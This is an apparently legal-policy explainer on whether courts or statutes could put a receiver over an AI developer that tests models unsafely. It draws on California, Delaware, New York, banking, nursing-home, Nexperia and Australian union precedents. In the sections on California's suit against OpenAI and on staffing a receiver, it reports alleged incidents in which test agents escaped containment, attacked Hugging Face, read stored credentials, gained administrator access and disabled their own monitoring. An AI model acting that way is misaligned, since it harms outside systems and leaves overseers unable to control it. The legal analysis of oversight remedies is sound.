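### Can a judge supervise a business and stay independent?

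Judges normally decide disputes that other people bring to them. A judge who appointed a receiver at an AI company would also supervise one side's daily work, and might have to decide whether that receiver had made a mistake. Bloomberg Law's *Teamsters Say Goodbye to U.S. Oversight 30 Years After Takeover* recalls that in 1988 Senator Orrin Hatch doubted any American court was capable of acting as a union's trustee, and AI experiments are much more technical than union elections.

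In *Cobell v. Norton* (2003), a judge had appointed a monitor to investigate how the Interior Department handled money it held for Native Americans. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the judge could not do this over the department's objection, because the monitor had become too much like an investigator and prosecutor working for the court. An AI company could make the same objection to a receiver who searched its records for new violations.

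Federal judges have long supervised railways, unions and bankrupt companies without running them personally. The Supreme Court upheld the appointment of an administrator for the sheet metal workers' union over the union's objection that he interfered with its self-government. A receiver who enforces a specific order is also easier to defend than an investigator with an open-ended mandate. The judge would decide whether the receiver followed the order, with help from independent experts if necessary, but would not choose the experiments.

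Private conversations between the judge and the receiver would be the biggest practical danger. In the Apple e-books case, Judge Cote proposed hearing from the monitor, Michael Bromwich, at least once a month without Apple present, while she was still handling related cases against the company. She dropped the idea after Apple objected. A receiver at an AI company may need to discuss a security flaw in secret, but can normally do so with the company's lawyers in the room. The judge, not the government, should set the receiver's fees, and could ask a different judge to hear complaints about the receiver's conduct.

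## Which general laws already let a court appoint a receiver over a company?

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is the most useful general law for a government dealing with an AI developer, because it expressly allows a judge to appoint a receiver to stop an unlawful business practice. It applies to almost any business, solvent or not. Delaware's company law mostly helps shareholders and creditors. New York's business fraud statute does not mention receivers, although a judge has used it to appoint a monitor at the Trump Organization.

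| Law | Who can ask | Main condition | Officer the law names |
|---|---|---|---|
| California UCL, section 17203 | Public prosecutors, or private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Receiver |
| California Corporations Code, section 25530 | The state's financial regulator | A breach of state securities law | Receiver, monitor, conservator or other court officer |
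| Delaware, section 226 | Shareholders | Deadlock, or an abandoned business | Custodian, or a receiver if the company is insolvent |
| Delaware, section 284 | State Attorney General | Abuse of the company's charter | Receiver or trustee, to wind the company up |
| Delaware, section 291 | Creditors or shareholders | Insolvency | Receiver |
| New York Executive Law, section 63(12) | State Attorney General | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality | None |

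### What section 17203 allows

Section 17203 of the California Business and Professions Code, *Injunctive Relief* (2023), lets a judge make any orders necessary to prevent unfair competition, "including the appointment of a receiver". A judge can also appoint a receiver to recover money or property that a business obtained unfairly, but prevention matters more for an AI developer. In federal court, the company's best argument would be that receivers exist to protect property, but section 17203 also lets California courts appoint them to prevent unfair competition.

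The word "necessary" helps the company, because a receiver is not necessary if a milder remedy would work. California judges apply this limit even when a statute specifically authorizes a receiver. In *City of Crescent City v. Reddy* (2017), an appeals court repeated that a judge must consider whether other remedies are available and effective before appointing one.

Lawyers call the words "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" the three "prongs" of the UCL.

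Under the unlawful prong, California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) "borrows" violations of other laws, as the California Supreme Court put it in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), so a breach of a labour or environmental law can also be a UCL violation. The unfair prong covers practices that break no other law. California's appeals courts disagree about how to apply it when the victims are not competitors. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and others ask whether it offends a policy already in a statute. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and a prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone relied on it.

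In the running example, if the developer falsely promised the public that it tested models on isolated machines, the state's strongest claim would be under the fraudulent prong. If the developer made no such promise, the state would have to show that the testing broke another law or persuade a judge that it was unfair.

The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue on the public's behalf. Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, private parties have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. If an escaped model damaged a company's servers, the company could probably meet that test.

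An advocacy group would find it harder. On November 12, 2026, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a court to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The groups may be able to rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which California's supreme court accepted that an organisation can lose "money or property" when its staff spend time responding to a harmful practice. But even if a judge agreed to hear the case, the groups would still be a long way from getting an order to stop the five companies' research.

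### Could a breach of SB 53 count as "unlawful"?

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) could probably let a court both enjoin unsafe testing and appoint a receiver, at least if the Attorney General brings the case. SB 53 has its own penalties but does not let the Attorney General seek an injunction against unsafe testing.

The best precedent is *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under a federal law on bank account disclosures, but the California Supreme Court let them base a UCL claim on violations of the same law. It reasoned that the UCL creates a separate claim with its own remedies. The California legislature can rule out such claims, as it did in its 2018 consumer privacy act, which bars people from using the act as a basis for private suits under any other law. SB 53 has no similar clause, and it expressly preserves existing remedies.

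Private groups would have a weaker case, because a judge might not let them use the UCL to get around the rule that only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties.

It may be harder to find a breach of SB 53 than to use one as the basis for a claim under another law, because SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own published framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, found that the framework OpenAI published for SB 53 in May 2026 largely covers models deployed outside the company. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework does cover internal use, but it may not be enforceable under SB 53. A careless test of an unreleased model could therefore fall outside the promises that the law enforces.

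SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk looks more promising for the state. But a claim based on SB 53 would be vulnerable if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's limits on state AI laws, so a careful prosecutor would also plead claims that don't depend on SB 53.

### How courts have used the UCL

Receivers under the UCL have mostly done the same job as receivers in SEC cases. In 2011 Kamala Harris, then California's Attorney General, sued a group of law firms and marketers accused of charging struggling homeowners to join worthless lawsuits against their lenders. A court froze assets and put businesses in the scheme into receivership.

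No published appellate decision appears to uphold the appointment of a receiver under section 17203 to make a solvent company's operations safer. California does allow courts to appoint receivers to make buildings safe. In *City of Santa Monica v. Gonzalez* (2008), the state supreme court upheld the appointment of a receiver over a dangerous house whose owner had ignored repair orders for years, but the city relied on a housing statute written for that purpose.

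The UCL has a better record of producing injunctions against large solvent companies. In May 2020 California and three cities sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors, using the UCL's unlawful prong to base their claim on violations of employment law. A judge ordered the companies to stop in August. They warned that they might have to suspend service in the state, but an appeals court upheld the order in October, reasoning that a company suffers no serious harm by having to obey the law.

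Twelve days later, voters passed Proposition 22, which let Uber, Lyft and similar companies keep their drivers as contractors. The companies had spent about $200 million promoting it. An AI developer facing a receiver would also have the money to promote a ballot measure, and could try to change the law that way.

Section 25530 of California's Corporations Code is a more complete clause. If a company breaks the state's securities law, the state's financial regulator can ask a judge to appoint a "receiver, monitor, conservator, or other designated fiduciary". With the judge's approval, this officer can use any or all of the powers of the company's directors and managers, and nobody can sue the officer for doing what the court authorised.

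Section 17203 has none of this detail. A company might argue that legislators who named monitors in one law left them out of the other on purpose, but this argument is weak because section 17203 lets a judge make "such orders or judgments" as are necessary and mentions a receiver only as an example. Still, without that detail, the judge would have to write the receiver's powers from scratch, and the company could dispute every one.

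A developer that lied to investors about its safety record could face a request for a receiver under section 25530. The judge would expect the receiver to protect investors, and it would be hard to justify disconnecting test machines for that purpose.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The main test of these powers against an AI developer began on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation it controls (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The state can add up to 100 more defendants.

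The state alleges that OpenAI removed or left out safeguards when it tested experimental models, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled these tests. In July, AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, carrying out some 17,600 actions, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The state says OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

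The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into Australian government data, made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki and gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it has disclosed publicly. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

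Bonta argues under the UCL that OpenAI misled people about its safety work and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also claims public nuisance, arguing that the danger to everyone who uses the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so it would be more useful against a developer that kept quiet about its testing.

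A nuisance claim can also lead to a receiver. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three former makers of lead paint responsible for a public nuisance and told the trial judge to hold a hearing on a suitable receiver for the fund that would pay to clean up old houses. The receiver would have controlled the fund but not the companies, which is much less than the government wants in the running example.

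According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants injunctions, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, any profits from the misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Neither that article nor EconoTimes' account mentions a request for a receiver or a monitor.

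Bonta could still ask for a receiver. The title of the complaint includes "other equitable relief", and once a defendant has contested a case, California law lets the judge grant any remedy that fits the facts in the complaint, even if the plaintiff didn't ask for it. Bonta would have little reason to ask now, before OpenAI has had a chance to obey or disobey an order.

The penalties could be trivial or large, depending on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. Counting every action in the Hugging Face attack would raise that to $44 million each. California courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

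OpenAI's reply that every major lab has the same problem is a weak legal defence, though it might influence how drastic an order a judge makes. The company's repairs may help it more. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments and better controls on its agents. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so a judge can refuse one if the problem is unlikely to happen again.

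Bonta's answer is that in October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The agents' ability to turn off their own monitoring is good evidence that the danger has not passed. No court had ruled on any of the claims by the end of November.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

California has a second way to put pressure on OpenAI, because a charity controls the company and state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring in October 2025.

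The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit, sets out the conditions Bonta required. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must disregard shareholders' profits and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit board's safety committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release. The nonprofit must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

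The agreement does not mention a receiver or a monitor. Bonta could ask the court to enforce a promise, and if OpenAI disobeyed the resulting order, the case would proceed much as in the running example.

A breach would be hard to prove because OpenAI promised that the safety committee would have certain powers, not that it would use them well. A badly isolated test does not break that promise. Bonta would have a stronger claim if he could prove that directors put profit ahead of the mission in a safety decision. He has publicly accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which is close to that claim, but he would need internal records to prove it.

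The committee seems to have used its powers. Not For Private Gain reports that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. But the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee, whose members are all part-time. If OpenAI lost in court, a judge who wanted a milder remedy than a receiver could order it to give the committee a proper staff and access to network records. That order would be much easier to defend on appeal than a receivership, and might be enough.

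Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, got similar commitments because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there. Under Delaware law she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Campaigners had wanted Bonta to do more under charity law. In a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, they asked him to make sure OpenAI's charitable assets went to independent nonprofits. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that one such petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable work.

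California has used charity law to take over a working organisation before, and it went badly. In January 1979 a judge put the Worldwide Church of God, a wealthy church based in Pasadena, into receivership at the state's request, after dissident members accused its leaders of misusing its money. Other members occupied the headquarters to keep the receiver out, then raised a bond that suspended the receivership. In 1980 the legislature sharply limited the Attorney General's power over churches, and the state dropped the case. Religious freedom made that case unusual, but an AI company also has loyal staff and influential supporters, and the state could lose the power it used if it took over too hastily.

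All of this applies only to OpenAI. No charity controls Google or Meta, so the state would have to rely on the UCL and nuisance law against them.

### What Delaware company law adds

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery appoints receivers more readily than most courts. But Delaware's company statute was written for disputes over ownership and debt, and it is of little use to a safety regulator.

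Section 291 lets creditors or shareholders ask for a receiver if the company is insolvent, which the developer in the running example is not. Section 226 applies to solvent companies, but only if the shareholders can't elect directors, the directors are so divided that the business is at risk, or the company has abandoned its business. The court then appoints a custodian, who normally keeps the business going.

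In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two founders had equal control and were deadlocked. The state's supreme court upheld the order in 2017. Nobody claimed that TransPerfect was failing its customers. A Delaware court can therefore take a healthy company out of its owners' control. On this ground, however, a shareholder has to ask and the company's leadership has to be divided, so the court could not act against an AI developer whose board unanimously supports unsafe testing.

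Delaware's Attorney General can use section 284 to ask the court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, and the court can then appoint a receiver to wind the company up. Closing a whole company because it failed to isolate some test machines would be far too severe. Delaware judges have also said they should use this power with great caution, even against companies whose agents repeatedly break the law.

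Chancery judges also claim an inherent power to appoint a receiver for a solvent company. They use it only when fraud or gross mismanagement threatens serious and imminent loss that nothing else can prevent. A shareholder could argue that a model's escape would expose the company to ruinous lawsuits. The argument is reasonable, but a receiver appointed on that basis would protect the company's value and only incidentally the public. A shareholder who expects large gains from the next model may also not want to make the argument.

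### New York and the Trump Organization

Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the state's Attorney General sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. A judge can grant an injunction, order restitution and damages, and in some cases cancel the business's registration certificate. The section does not mention receivers or monitors.

In September 2022 Attorney General Letitia James used it to sue Donald Trump and the Trump Organization, accusing them of exaggerating the value of properties to get better loans and insurance. That November, nearly a year before the trial, Justice Arthur Engoron appointed Barbara Jones, a retired federal judge, to monitor the company's financial statements and major asset transfers. The Trump Organization was solvent, and it kept running its hotels and golf courses while she monitored it.

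In September 2023 Engoron found that Trump and the company had committed fraud. He cancelled the certificates of several Trump businesses and told the two sides to suggest receivers who could manage the businesses' dissolution. An appeals court paused the cancellation the following month. In February 2024, after the trial, Engoron withdrew the cancellation because he thought three more years of monitoring and a new compliance director would be enough, so no receiver ever took over.

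In August 2025, an appeals court threw out the financial penalty of about half a billion dollars but left the monitoring in place. Both sides appealed again.

The case is strong support for putting a monitor inside a solvent private company under a statute that doesn't mention one, but it offers little support for appointing a receiver. Engoron wanted receivers to dissolve businesses, not to improve them, and he changed his mind once he had a milder option that seemed to work, which an AI developer would cite in opposing a receivership.

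In July 2024 another New York judge, Justice Joel Cohen, declined to appoint even a monitor over the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun rights group, after a jury found that its leaders had committed financial misconduct. He thought a monitor would be disruptive and expensive, and he worried about the government supervising a group that exists to express political views.

From January 2027, section 63(12) could partly replace the injunction clause that New York's legislators removed from the RAISE Act. The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a developer that repeatedly broke the act, because section 63(12) covers repeated illegal acts. A single violation, even a serious one, might not be enough.

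### The running example in a California court

Suppose California's Attorney General sues the developer in San Francisco under the UCL and public nuisance law, and the judge agrees that the testing was dangerous and the company's public assurances were misleading. The wording of the injunction would matter a great deal, partly because in California an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires a party to do something new, but usually not one that forbids something. An appeal could put an order to build isolated systems on hold for a year or more, but an order not to run unreleased models on any machine that can reach the internet would probably stay in force.

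The company disobeys. After a warning and a second chance, network records show that agents on two test systems have again reached outside computers.

A federal judge could now try a fine of several million dollars a day, but a California judge's options are much weaker. The UCL allows a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. At one violation a day, a year of disobedience would cost about $2.2 million, which a large developer would hardly notice. The ordinary fine for contempt is up to $1,000. A judge can also jail someone who refuses to perform a specific act until they perform it, but would be reluctant to jail an engineering executive who says the problem is difficult.

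The weakness of these penalties makes a receiver easier to justify. The company's main defence would be that the judge should try milder remedies first, but a California court would not need long to try them.

Contempt would be harder to prove in California than in a federal civil case, because the state's courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt before they punish anyone for it. But the state wouldn't need a contempt finding to get a receiver. Section 17203 only requires that the receiver be necessary to prevent the practice, and California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint a receiver after judgment to carry it into effect. The Attorney General would do best to ask for contempt and a receiver at the same hearing, because if the contempt charge failed because of doubt about who was to blame, the evidence might still show that the company could not be trusted to isolate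 its machines.

The company would appeal, and it could suspend the receivership by posting a bond in an amount the judge sets, which a rich developer could easily afford. The ban on connected test machines would stay in force during the appeal, which is another reason to write it as a prohibition.

### What the order would contain

A judge who agreed to a narrow receivership might use terms like these:

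| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Testing | The receiver approves every network connection on systems that run unreleased models, and can switch off a system that breaks the injunction. The company still chooses its experiments. |
| Credentials | The company hands over administrator access to the test network within 24 hours. The receiver may not copy any model. |
| Release decisions | The board decides. The receiver certifies only whether the company ran its tests on isolated systems. |
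| Staff | A named team takes instructions from the receiver, and the company may not punish anyone for cooperating. |
| Budget | The company pays into a separate account, up to a limit that the judge sets each quarter. |
| Reporting | The receiver reports to the judge monthly, with a public version that leaves out security details, and reports any escape immediately. |
| End date | The order ends after 12 months unless the state proves that it is still needed, or earlier if the company complies for 90 days and shows that the controls will last. |

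The term on release decisions would probably cause the most argument. The state might want the receiver to be able to block a release, since a company could otherwise release the model without certifying anything and accept a small penalty. But the injunction in this example concerns testing. A judge could make certification a condition of release for models that the company had tested on connected machines, and leave other releases alone.

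The budget term should cap what the receiver can spend. New network controls might cost a few million dollars, but a receiver who thinks safety requires a new data centre should have to persuade the judge first.

For engineers who work on both testing and training, the staff term should say which hours or machines the receiver controls, because a company that wanted to obstruct a receiver would probably start by keeping key people too busy to help.

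### Finding someone who could do it

Few people know how to contain an AI agent that is good at hacking, and many of them work for the developer or its competitors. California law bars anyone with an interest in the case from serving as receiver unless both sides agree in writing, and a rival's engineer would be a bad choice even with that consent. A retired judge like Barbara Jones could run the process fairly but could not tell whether a sandbox, the closed environment where a model is tested, was secure.

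The most realistic receiver is probably an experienced manager with a small technical team drawn from universities, government laboratories and security firms. The team would need time to learn the developer's systems, and the developer's engineers would have to teach it. If the engineers can't or won't, it may be safer to keep the machines off.

Model weights are another security problem. They are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Every new person with access adds some risk, but a receiver in charge of network connections does not need the weights and could work on the company's premises with access only to the controls. The receiver's passwords would need particular care, because Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's stored credentials. If an order put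 the receiver's credentials in the same place, the agents the receiver was appointed to contain could read those too.

Safety engineers who dislike the receivership might leave, and they could join another lab right away because California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. The receiver could offer them bonuses from the testing budget, but company shares are often worth far more to them, and the board controls those. Some engineers might welcome a receiver if managers had been overruling them. The judge should hear from the engineers before making the order, because a plan that depends on a small team will not work if most of its members intend to resign.

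The test machines may also be outside California. In *Booth v. Clark* (1854), the US Supreme Court held that a receiver has no automatic power over property outside the territory of the court that appointed them. A California judge can order a company based in the state to disconnect its machines in Texas, and can hold it in contempt if it refuses. But the receiver would need a Texas court's help to demand entry to a Texas data centre owned by someone else. The Texas court would usually cooperate, but it might take weeks.

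Enforcing the receivership in other countries would be slower and less predictable. If the developer rented computers in Norway or the United Arab Emirates, a local court might not recognise the receiver. The judge who appointed the receiver could then forbid the company to test unreleased models anywhere the receiver can't inspect. The company would probably object that a court in San Francisco was trying to regulate the whole world, but it could still run the tests in the United States.

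## What do laws that expressly allow the takeover of one company contain?

These laws specify who can order a takeover, what must have gone wrong first and what the person put in charge may do. Most also cover who pays and how control returns to the owners. The most useful templates for a law covering AI developers are American banking law, which treats defiance of a final order as grounds for a takeover, and American nursing home rules, which let a temporary manager correct particular failings. Recent takeovers of a Dutch chipmaker and an Australian construction union show that much can go wrong even when judges approve.

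### Banks that defy their regulator

The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises American national banks, can put a bank under a conservator without asking a judge. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act lists 13 grounds for doing so, at 12 U.S.C. 1821(c)(5). Most concern money, such as insolvency or too little capital, but they also include hiding the bank's books and wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order. On the same grounds, the Comptroller can appoint a receiver, who sells the bank or winds it up.

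A solvent bank that defies a final order is in much the same position as the developer in the running example. The bank can argue at a hearing that its conduct was safe, and it can appeal. If it loses and then disobeys, the regulator can replace its managers without having to prove the danger again. Congress included a similar ground for takeover in *12 USC 4617*, which governs takeovers of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

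*12 USC 203* lets the Comptroller of the Currency appoint a conservator for a bank without notice or a hearing. The bank then has 20 days to sue, and a judge can reverse the appointment only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The conservator gets all the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers unless the Comptroller limits them. The Comptroller can return control of the bank once that is safe and in the public interest.

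The Comptroller can act before a hearing because of the risk of a bank run. An AI regulator would have a much weaker case for that power.

### Temporary managers in nursing homes

American nursing homes that take federal Medicare or Medicaid money must meet federal standards. If a home fails badly, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services or the state can appoint a temporary manager. *Temporary management*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the manager hire, dismiss and reassign staff, spend the home's money and change its procedures to correct the deficiencies. Anyone who owns part of the home or has worked there in the past two years is ineligible.

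Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials choose among temporary management, withholding payments and other remedies based partly on whether a nursing home's failings are isolated, form a pattern or are widespread. The home can appeal the finding that it broke the rules, but not the choice of remedy.

A nursing home can refuse to let the manager in, but CMS or the state must then end its participation in Medicare and Medicaid, which most homes could not survive. The manager leaves once the home complies with the standards and can keep complying without help. The second condition is worth copying, because a company under supervision may behave well only until the supervisor leaves.

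GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, described temporary management as an infrequently used alternative to cutting off a nursing home's funding. If residents are in immediate danger, the home has only 23 days to remove that danger, with or without a temporary manager.

Temporary management of nursing homes had mixed results. I Advance Senior Care's *‘Temporary management’ imposed on inadequate facilities* reports GAO's finding that most homes fixed their problems in the short term. Ten returned to compliance under a temporary manager, and nine of those were still in the federal programmes in August 2009. But officials told GAO that five homes continued to have problems, and the state had to send another manager to two of them within two years.

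California has a similar power over health facilities. The California Department of Public Health requires the manager to try to eliminate an immediate danger of death or permanent injury, or to finish moving the residents elsewhere. An AI law could likewise let a receiver choose between making a test system safe and shutting it down in an orderly way.

### Plants that have to keep running

Under the Atomic Energy Act (*42 USC 2238*), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order the takeover and operation of a nuclear plant whose licence it has revoked. The Commission must first find that public convenience and necessity or its own production programme requires the plant to keep operating, and consult the relevant federal or state regulator. The operator can challenge the revocation in a federal appeals court.

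The takeover lasts as long as the Commission thinks it is needed, or until a new licence takes effect. The government must pay just compensation for using the plant. A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*, lets the Commission order a licensed facility to operate if Congress has declared a war or national emergency. That rule also requires compensation for any damage.

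Britain passed a similar law for steel on a single Saturday in April 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act lets a minister direct how a steel company in England uses its equipment. If the company disobeys, officials can enter by force and run the equipment themselves. The act left ownership with Jingye and set no end date.

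These laws address a different problem from the one in the running example, where nobody needs the dangerous tests to continue. They would be more relevant if a hospital system or power grid came to depend on a model whose developer had lost the right to operate it. Regulators might then hesitate to punish the developer unless they could keep the model running.

### Nexperia: a minister's veto

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that car manufacturers need in huge numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order against Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

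In *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs Karremans told parliament that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. The minister's order under the Goods Availability Act allowed ordinary production to continue but let him block harmful decisions for up to a year. He could also reverse such decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

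The order gave the minister a veto but did not put anyone new in charge, though many news reports called it a seizure. Even the veto relied on a broad reading of the act. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains that the act lets ministers order a company to preserve goods, keep them where they are or leave them unused. Wingtech challenged the order.

The veto also needed the cooperation of the people it was meant to restrain. In an answer to parliament, available on the Dutch political database 1848, the minister explained that the order worked through head office's control over its subsidiaries, so the board's cooperation was very important. A court had made that cooperation more likely by suspending the chief executive.

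### Nexperia: a court's takeover

The court was the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. Some of Nexperia's directors had asked it to investigate. Under general Dutch company law, the chamber can order an inquiry if there are sound reasons to doubt that a company is being run properly, and can impose temporary measures in the meantime.

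In October 2025 the chamber suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech. It appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Just Auto reports that Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, complaining that the chamber had made its first rulings in a single day without hearing Wingtech's side.

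The chamber kept the measures in place in February 2026 and ordered a full investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's statement *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares and had only temporarily lost its majority of votes. The one remaining share let the owner attend meetings and see shareholder information. The minister's order had played no part in the decision.

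The takeover was therefore carried out under ordinary company law rather than the emergency law written for ministers, which produced a veto. The Dutch procedure is much broader than the Delaware statutes on custodians because it does not require a deadlock or insolvency. It also doesn't always require a dissenting director, since a public prosecutor attached to the Amsterdam court can request an inquiry in the public interest. A Dutch AI developer with reckless management could probably face such an inquiry today.

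### What it did to the supply of chips

China responded in October 2025 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop making some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers.

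China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19 as a gesture of goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him when it moved production resources or knowledge between sites. But by then the company had split. The Chinese unit accused head office of cutting off its supply of silicon wafers, and head office accused the unit of ignoring instructions.

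Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses, as Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports. Its revenue for the year held steady at $2.04 billion. Wingtech's revenue, by contrast, fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares have lost more than 70% of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

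Wingtech is now suing in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and control of Nexperia, and the court has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain, as Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and withdraw two of its Chinese claims or face fines of up to €300 million. It also confirmed that its appointees could look for a long-term solution. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the appointees are asking investors about buying a majority or minority stake, though they say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Wingtech calls their plans expropriation and intends to appeal.

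Wingtech's complaint deserves some sympathy, because the court described the share transfer as temporary in February, and nine months later its appointees were looking for potential buyers for the company. They may have no better option, since they think returning control to Wingtech would put the business at serious risk from export controls. An AI law should still specify whether a receiver can sell anything, because owners will fight a temporary loss of control much harder if they expect it to become permanent.

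The split also shows that enforcement can fail abroad. The court's appointees controlled the Dutch head office but lost control of the Chinese factories. A developer's foreign subsidiary could break away in the same way if it had its own copy of a model.

### The union that got its own statute

In 2024 the Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union (CFMEU), one of Australia's most powerful unions, faced allegations of corruption, violence and criminal infiltration. That August, the Parliament of Australia responded with the *Fair Work (Registered Organisations) Amendment (Administration) Act 2024*, which dealt only with the union's construction division.

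The act let a minister put the division into administration, without having to give the union a hearing, if the minister was satisfied that this was in the public interest. The attorney-general made the decision on August 23, the day the act came into force, and Mark Irving, a lawyer, became administrator.

Irving controlled the division's property and affairs and could do anything its officers could do. He could dismiss staff, expel members and disqualify officers for up to five years. He could also demand documents and help from current and former staff and from the union's contractors, with at least 14 days' notice. Anyone who tried to stop the administration from working could go to prison for two years. The union pays for the administration.

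The administration lasts five years at most. The minister can end it early only if the administrator asks and, during the first three years, also certifies that the division is working lawfully and effectively. This makes it hard for a minister friendly to the union to end the administration early, but it also gives the administrator a lot of influence over how long his own job lasts. The administrator must report every six months, and the minister must give the reports to Parliament.

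### Why the High Court upheld it

Two ousted officers from the Queensland branch challenged the law in *Ravbar & Anor v Commonwealth of Australia & Ors* (2025). They argued that Parliament had no power to pass it, and that it restricted political communication, let politicians do a court's job, and took property without fair compensation. All seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected all four arguments.

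The Australian Government Solicitor, which acted for the government in the case, summarises the judges' reasoning in *Legal update no. 331* (2025). On the first argument, the judges held that Parliament could rely on its power to make laws about corporations, mainly because most of the union's members work for corporations.

The argument about political communication came closer to succeeding. Most of the judges agreed that the law burdened it, because members lost control of money they could have spent on campaigns and donations. But they thought the burden was reasonable given the aim of making the division run lawfully and in its members' interests again. Justice Jagot thought the law also aimed to suppress the union's political activity, and Chief Justice Gageler partly agreed, but neither would have struck it down.

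The officers' third argument was that only a court can punish people. The judges replied that the law was not a punishment, even though officials lost their jobs under it, because its purpose was to repair the organisation. They did not have to decide whether the takeover acquired anyone's property, because the act provides for reasonable compensation if it does and so could not be invalid on that ground.

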